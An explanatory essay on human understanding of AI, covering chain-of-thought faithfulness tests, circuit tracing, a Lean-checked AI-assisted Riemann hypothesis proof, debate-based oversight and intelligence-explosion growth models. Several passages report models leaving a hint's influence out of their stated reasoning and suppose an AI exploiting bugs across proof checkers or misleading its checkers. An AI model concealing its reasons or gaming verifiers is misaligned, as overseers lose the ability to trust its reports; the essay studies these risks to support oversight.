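Unlike AlphaGo, a language model can describe its reasons in words. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The working is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, but it can be sensible and easy to read without being faithful.

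Researchers often test for this with hints like the one about the professor. A hint that changes a model's answer is part of the cause, so the model's written reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 reasoning models. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7 percent. The rate varied widely across models, as the results for these eight show.

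| Model | Influenced answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

Within the families in the table, the stronger models did better on this test, whereas they should have done worse if models became harder to understand as they became more capable. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale beat the older DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-27B beat the older QwQ-32B, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model beat the one with 7 billion. But these are only three pairs, and their makers trained them differently. Mentioning a hint is also easy, and the models all date from March 2026 or earlier. The result does not rule out Brcic and Yampolskiy's worry that a system with a better model of its checkers could mislead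 them more easily.

The percentages also depend on the method used to judge whether an answer acknowledged the hint. The table uses judgments from a Claude Sonnet model. A second method, with two stages of checking, raised the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 97.6 percent and lowered the figure for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think to 71.9 percent.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* challenges the test itself, arguing that working can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, a distinction that also matters in the mortgage example. A model might start by favouring the professor's option, then find a genuine argument for it and write that argument down. The working would leave out that the model began by favouring that option, but the argument might still have decided the answer. The opposite error is also possible, since a model can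 mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

A simpler problem is that language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model may change its answer between two attempts at the same question. Some of the switches to the hinted option would therefore have happened without the hint, leaving nothing to acknowledge. Researchers can estimate how many by asking the question several times without the hint.

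### Tracing a single answer

Researchers can examine a model's computation instead of relying on the model's own account. One of the main techniques is circuit tracing, which maps how a model arrived at a single answer.

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore replace parts of the model with more readable components trained to approximate the originals, as *WASD* (2026) explains. The new components have many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, and each tends to represent one thing.

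The researchers then give the stand-in a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the calculation as a feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the next one. In an invented example, if a feature for "France" had an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to the answer "Paris", it would add 2 to the score for "Paris". The result is a network of arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the possible next words.

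Such a map leaves out a good deal of the decision:

- It describes the stand-in, so it is accurate only where the stand-in behaves like the original model.
- It applies to one prompt, and another wording may need another map.
- Researchers hold the model's attention fixed at the values it had for that prompt. Attention determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so the map can show what information flowed from a word but not why the model drew on that word.
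- They delete weak connections to make the map readable, and many weak influences can add up to a strong one.

People also have to interpret what is left. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to models that handle images as well as text. There, the computer generates the map and human experts work out the final circuit from it. Two experts might group the same features differently, so the explanation depends partly on their judgement.

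Researchers can still use circuit tracing to check a model's stated reasons. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* applies it to selected words in the model's written working, producing a small map for each sentence that researchers can compare with the stated reasoning. If a model wrote that it had chosen an answer because of a scientific fact, but the map showed that a professor's opinion in the prompt had influenced the answer most, researchers would have good reason to distrust the explanation. Because the map is only an approximation, they would still need to remove the professor from the prompt and see whether the answer changed.

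## Can a result be trusted when no one understands it?

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. In November 2026 they confirmed within a day that a proof of their most famous open problem was correct, although nobody, including the man who had released it, understood all of it.

The problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, those divisible only by themselves and one, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. Primes appear irregularly but become rarer at a steady average rate, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Below a million, the formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number.

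Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. Mathematicians picture these numbers as points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. As Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains, the hypothesis is that all the other points lie on the straight line where the first coordinate is one-half. If any of them lay off that line, errors in the count of primes could be larger.

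### Alpöge and Claude

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. According to the Hindustan Times, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps, including how long to make a chain of transformations called theta lifts. To study the primes up to a number N, the proof applies about √N of these transformations in a row, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

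Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Instead of a conventional paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

Many reports also mentioned an English version of more than 250,000 pages. According to Business Standard, Alpöge later wrote that the page count was a joke he had not expected anyone to take literally. He could not produce a readable write-up and did not want to attach a poor one to such a problem, so he went for length instead. The code was real, though he admitted it was "full of garbage".

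The same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reported some days later that mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft. They had accepted Alpöge's much longer proof within a day because programs could check it.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees studied it for four years and were only 99 percent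 sure it was correct. So in 2003 Hales started a project to turn it into a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and was finished in 2014. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Checking a proof in Lean works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics.
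2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, often using shortcuts, such as a command to simplify an equation.
3. A large part of Lean called the elaborator expands the shortcuts into elementary steps.
4. A much smaller program, the kernel, goes through the steps. It accepts each one only if a fixed rule of logic allows it, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.
5. Lean lists the axioms that the proof relies on, which exposes anything the author assumed without proving it.

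A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows how simple these steps are. Lean builds the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number. It defines addition by two rules: adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and each time the number being added goes up by one, so does the total. The first rule gives 2 + 0 = 2. The second rule then makes 2 + 1 the next number, 3, and 2 + 2 the number after that, 4.

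Following such rules is tedious but requires no insight, so the checker can be far less capable than the system that found the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that using one computer to check another's work sounds circular, but Claude works by statistics and can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot, while the kernel is a conventional program that follows its instructions literally.

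### Why one checker was not enough

The kernel can still contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeating a simple procedure (halve an even number, or triple an odd one and add one) always leads to 1 eventually. Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" any other statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

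Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The false proof had also passed an older version of nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its programmer had copied that part of the design.

If two checkers each missed one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. That calculation assumes that nobody is looking for a proof that gets past both. Kumar's proof used one checker's bug to hide an expression that the other wrongly accepted, and a capable AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might search for such combinations. More checkers help most when different people write them from scratch and maintain them.

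*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes several more checkers that came with Lean by October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory contains none. This rules out mistakes in the checker's own program, but not in the software that turns it into something a computer can run. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, therefore used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Although Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and a program that checked it, other people's checkers also accepted the Riemann proof, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche.

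The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in his proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled his code and obtained the same file of elementary steps. They ran the checkers on this file rather than on the code itself, so that any malicious instructions in the code could not interfere.

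*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Xataka reports that Andrew Sutherland, who ran further checks at MIT, put the chance of anything being wrong at roughly zero.

### What people still have to read

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it does not confirm that this statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³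 + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is harmless, because no valid proof of the false statement exists. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true only because no such n exists. Lean would accept a very short proof, but that proof would have no bearing on Fermat's problem.

Buzzard found a related gap in the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper claiming to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proved only one of the paper's lesser results. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it proved the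 main theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. Its one-line statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it carefully. Volunteers put that line in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly the same statement. A number theorist can understand the line and the definitions behind it without reading any of the proof. If every checker is sound and the statement is right, the conclusion is true even if people misunderstand a step in the 17 million lines.

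Other statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them, and he thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

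### Too badly explained, or too long for a lifetime?

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, an interviewer had been asking mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had verified but no human could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes their answers.

Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read would not count, for him, as a proof of the hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers does mathematics because he wants to understand, so he would ask the AI how it had solved the problem. He pointed out that people need proofs because their intuitions can be wrong, but that checking an idea with a proof is different from understanding it.

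De Moura thought a proof that people could be highly confident in would be a great achievement even if no one understood it at first, because researchers could break it up and study one part at a time. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hoped AI would become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. Terence Tao of UCLA said a solution does not always come with a clear explanation, and he saw more promise in people working with powerful AI tools than in a machine producing the answer in one go.

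These positions are compatible, because de Moura was mostly talking about verification and Ellenberg and Kontorovich about comprehension. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto asked what would stop people from understanding the proof. It might be badly explained, in which case many mathematicians would try to work it out, with help from AI. Or it might be so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. He thought a proof that complex would make him more confident of something he already firmly believed, but would not much change his life as a mathematician.

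At first, Alpöge's proof seemed too long for anyone to read. Reading its 17 million lines at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 97 years. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8 percent, and their shorter version never compiled.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version they had produced with Claude. It proved the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which would take the same reader a little over five months to read. ITHome explains that Sernau expanded the proof's definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it, and packed it up again, replacing some sections with new arguments. Rubinstein reports that the new version passed all the checks the next day. Sernau's team also published a more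 readable version of about 300,000 lines, but no mathematician had read the proof through when the team released the two versions.

People have also begun to extract the ideas. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one difficult estimate about primes and two later stages that derive the hypothesis from it by well-understood methods. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea, which is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In a simple case, a whole number that is a multiple of 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. The proof uses a far more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size to control the count of primes.

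Rubinstein wrote his own guide with the help of three AI systems, and it had reached 265 pages by 22 November. He aims to present the argument in the style of ordinary number theory, but the guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation on 2 December, in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. The gaps in both accounts are in the difficult estimate, so people can now follow the route to the hypothesis better than they can understand why the estimate is true.

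After twelve days, the evidence already suggested that much of the difficulty came from poor explanation. The first version's length was a poor measure of how hard the ideas were, since later versions left out so much of it. But 76,000 lines of dense code may still contain ideas that are hard to grasp, and an argument can be short enough to read without making clear why the theorem is true.

Many mathematicians had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which almost all of them already believed, would provide ideas they could use elsewhere. James Maynard of Oxford said, "We really wanted to know why it was true," the Hindustan Times reports. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who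 had found the right volume in a library of every possible book, without claiming to have written it.

### The four-colour theorem

Fifty years earlier, mathematicians had faced a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem that nobody could follow in full. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour, provided each region is in one piece. Three are not always enough. Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another, so each needs its own colour.

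In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. They supposed that some map needed five colours, and considered one with as few regions as possible. They showed that such a map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer showed that if a certain smaller map could be coloured with four colours, the original could be too. The smaller map can be, because the original was supposed to be the smallest that could not. So four colours are enough for the original, which is a contradiction.

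Mathematicians could understand that strategy from the start, but they could not carry out all the casework by hand. They also had to trust a program written specially for the task, until Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. By contrast, independent programs had checked every step of Alpöge's proof within a day, but mathematicians did not yet understand its strategy.

In the interviews, Tao cited the four-colour theorem as a result that still has no conceptually clear proof. People know that four colours are enough but have no satisfying account of why. This may not happen with the Riemann hypothesis, because its proof is not mainly a long list of cases. ITHome reports that the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of Alpöge's code. The rest built the tools for it, including much established mathematics that was missing from Lean's library. Experts can learn and reuse such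 tools.

### Asking authors to explain

Some institutions now want evidence of understanding as well as a correct result. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee introduced the rule as an experiment because it believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public under the authors' names. By November 2026 the list contained 1,665 papers, about twice as many as for each of the two previous meetings.

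Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, made a similar proposal for journals in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. He argued that they should require authors to explain what is new in their work, why it matters and what AI contributed. He wrote this before the Lean communities confirmed Alpöge's proof, but he was concerned that even a valid proof may provide no insight.

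People can fluently explain arguments that turn out to be wrong, so a video cannot show that a theorem is true. An author can also produce a formal proof without understanding it. Alpöge said he could not have explained every part of his proof on the day he released it, so a rule like STOC's might have kept a correct proof of the most famous problem in mathematics out of the conference for a while. That delay may be acceptable for a conference, whose purpose is partly to spread ideas, but it would be a serious drawback for someone who only needed to know whether the theorem was true.

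### Decisions that Lean cannot check

Most decisions can't be checked with a proof assistant like Lean. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city replace half its bus routes with minibuses that passengers book by phone. Before anyone could write a formal proof that this was right, the councillors would have to define "right". They may disagree about how to weigh lower costs against longer walks for elderly passengers. Even if they agreed, the plan's success would depend on how people behaved, which nobody can derive from axioms.

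The councillors can still verify parts of the recommendation. They can redo the arithmetic, look up the figures it cites, and check whether it leaves out any passengers. They can also try the minibuses in one district for six months and compare that district with a similar one that keeps its buses. But the trial would show only what happened in that district during those months. If the city must decide now whether to sell its only bus depot, the councillors cannot try out both choices.

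This difference between mathematics and policy may also affect how good the recommendations are, since Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When people cannot verify an answer directly, they have to judge the reasons given for it. Researchers have therefore tested whether a debate between two AI systems helps people, or weaker models, judge answers they could not have worked out alone.

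Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two stronger models that could read the story argued for different answers, and the judges had to decide which was right. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that really appeared in it.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with debate |
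|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the weaker model knew almost nothing useful before the debate. Debate reduced the people's error rate from 40 percent to 12 percent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were better at persuading them. This is evidence that a more persuasive AI isn't necessarily more misleading, at least when an equally able opponent can answer it.

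But the judges lacked information rather than intelligence, since most of them could presumably have answered the questions if they had read the stories. They could also rely on the marked quotations, as mathematicians rely on Lean. Councillors deciding whether to sell a bus depot have no equally reliable source on what will happen afterwards.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a difference in ability. It used weaker language models as judges and included questions in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. On the other questions, judges that were shown a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges that answered on their own.

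## Could AI improve fast enough to leave human understanding behind?

Proofs, trials and debates all take time, so people may fail to follow an AI system's decisions because there are too many of them. Suppose a bank employee can review and understand 40 loan decisions a day, and the bank's AI system at first makes 40 a day. If that number doubles every year, after five years the system makes 1,280 a day and she can review only one in 32, even though each decision is no harder to follow. If she chose her 40 at random, she could still estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but she would probably miss a rare and serious one.

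In the 1998 debate, recorded by Finney and colleagues, Finney suggested that something similar might happen to whole societies. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead and others hanging back, which he called "social shear". Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could use, and that growth had long been limited by how fast they could absorb change. On that view, most of the extra ideas would pile up unused. But Hanson's answer assumes that people choose which ideas to adopt, and an AI system that acts on its own ideas would remove that limit.

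### Yudkowsky's doublings

The bank's system gets busier at a steady rate. In his 1990s essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the rate of improvement itself kept rising. Hanson thought the essay was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

At the time, engineers were doubling the speed of computers about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that computers as capable as the engineers took over this work, and that each doubling still needed two years of thinking. The first doubling would take two calendar years. The machines would then think twice as fast, so they would finish the next two years of thinking in one year, the next in six months, and the next in three:

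2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Each term covers half of the remaining distance to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Three years in, the machines are only four times as fast as when they started. After ten doublings they are 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half is left.

No real computer can become infinitely fast, so at least one of the assumptions has to fail before the four years are up. The important question is how far the process gets before that happens.

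### The general model

Yudkowsky's example is one case of a simple equation:

dS/dt = kS^p

Here S is the speed of the machines or, more loosely, how good they are at improving AI. The left side is the rate at which S rises, and k is a constant. The exponent p determines how strongly progress depends on the level the machines have already reached. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, so with p = 2 it takes half as long. If k is 1/4 and S starts at 1, the solution for p = 2 is S = 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years. S is then 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, as in Yudkowsky's example.

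The table shows what happens for different values of p if the first doubling always takes two years.

| p | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to grow about a thousandfold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 6 months | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1 year | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | Never |
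| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 4 years | 150 years | Never |

If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and S reaches infinity in finite time. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The constant k matters too. Exponential growth that doubled S every two months would multiply it a thousandfold in 20 months, much sooner than any case in the table. Whether people can keep up therefore depends on the present pace as well as on whether p is above 1.

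### Hanson asks for evidence

Hanson accepted the arithmetic but questioned whether more computing power speeds up hardware research. In one of the two versions of the claim he considered, the pace depends on all human thinking, with or without computers. But for most of history the population grew while computer hardware did not improve. The population had also tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time.

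In the other version, only the thinking that goes into hardware research counts. Hanson believed the number of people doing such research had grown over the previous half-century without a proportional fall in the doubling time, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the doubling time. Sullivan added that the feedback loop was already running, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected it to continue, but saw no reason for it to be explosive rather than exponential.

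Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that it was not a plausible scenario, since nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still called it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thinking. He argued that once technology improves the intelligence that produces it, progress no longer follows the curve it followed when humans drove it.

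Positive feedback alone does not produce an explosion. With p = 0.5, machines four times as good improve twice as fast in absolute terms, but they have four times as far to go to double again, so their next doubling takes twice as long. To predict an explosion, Yudkowsky needed evidence about how strong the feedback would be.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case that the feedback will be too weak. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, bringing a fundamental break in human history. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and disputes only the assumptions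 about growth.

He first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and an existing trend is not enough. World population, for example, grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it became infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

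Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law only by putting far more labour and money into research. These are roughly the figures Hanson had asked for. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve the problem, because the easy discoveries would still be gone.

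This weakens the feedback, but not necessarily enough to stop an explosion. Suppose machines do the research, and each doubling of their speed doubles the effort they can put in. Each doubling will then take less time than the last as long as it needs less than twice the effort. In Yudkowsky's example, each needs the same effort as the last. Chips went through about 21 doublings under Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in research effort means that each needed roughly 14 percent more effort than the last. That gives a p of about 1.8, well inside the explosive range. Moore's law therefore supports Thorstad's objection only if doubling the machines' speed increases research effort by much less than a factor of two.

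Bottlenecks could limit how fast AI improves. Thorstad borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. In hardware, the slow part may be mining materials, building factories or generating power. Such a limit would prevent Yudkowsky's infinite series of doublings, but progress might still be too fast for people to follow, since a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

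Physical and financial limits would also stop growth eventually. Transistors are already about ten atoms wide, forcing more energy through a circuit can overheat it, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. An intelligence explosion must therefore end, but machines could far surpass people before it does.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

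That comparison depends heavily on the units. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 points means about a hundred to one. A program that gains rating points at a steady rate is therefore improving linearly when measured by its rating, but exponentially when measured by its odds of beating its original version. Neither unit measures how much better the program would be at designing its successor, which determines p. Thorstad is right that defenders of the hypothesis need to specify what they mean by a doubling of intelligence.

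### The arguments from Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad uses these objections against two well-known arguments for Good's intelligence explosion, a runaway series of ever better machines. One comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor could then design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. In support, Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

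Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is poor evidence about what would happen after many rounds of improvement. He also objects that the example wrongly equates intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet unable to design a computer.

Bostrom's argument from 2014 comes closer to specifying p. He divides two quantities:

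rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If the machines do the designing, optimization power grows in proportion to their intelligence, I. Constant recalcitrance then gives p = 1, while recalcitrance that falls as 1/I gives p = 2. Bostrom assumed falling recalcitrance in a model where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

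He suggested several ways in which recalcitrance could stay low. Programmers might simplify a computer copy of a human brain so that it ran faster, give a system a whole library to learn from, or find the one insight it lacked. Thorstad accepts that the first two might help but sees no evidence that they would keep helping for long, and he thinks the suggestion of a missing insight only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

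Bostrom cited Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, was falling. If capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, each extra unit must take less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that transistors are not units of intelligence and that the effort was not constant, and he concludes that recalcitrance was rising. For hardware, that conclusion is wrong on Bostrom's definition, which counts effort per unit added, not per doubling. Twenty-one doublings multiply the number of transistors more than two million times, so even with an eighteenfold rise in effort, the effort behind each additional transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. Thorstad's point about intelligence still stands, because nobody has shown that intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors.

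### How much AI speeds up AI research

Thorstad had to rely on the history of other technologies, but researchers can now measure what happens when AI systems help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews.

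Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
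- Including models from all developers gave 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of this.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, had not caused the acceleration. It also found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. This counts against Thorstad's bottlenecks already slowing research, but 12 months is short compared with the sustained growth he was writing about. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

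Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

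Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This could be consistent with a twofold speed-up for the company. If 55 percent of the work went 12 times faster and the rest went no faster, all of it would take about half as long. But people are also poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing, and its use of questions that respondents find hard to answer accurately.

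Counting code is more objective but has its own problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this would make a researcher more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people, not from AI doing research alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares how AI might progress to an employee's career. A junior employee fixes a fault that someone else has described, a more experienced one works out how to investigate a slow network,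 and a senior one decides which problems are worth working on. People may lose track of individual fixes long before AI chooses the problems, just as managers already lose track of the individual fixes their staff make.

### One step up, or continuing acceleration?

A single rise in speed does not show that p is above 1. If a company adopts better tools and then improves at a faster but steady rate, k has gone up and growth is still exponential. Growth would be hyperbolic only if the rate kept rising as the models got better.

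AI progress has sped up before, when AI was not yet doing much of the research. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024. The group links this to the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. People can therefore roughly double the pace of progress with a good idea of their own.

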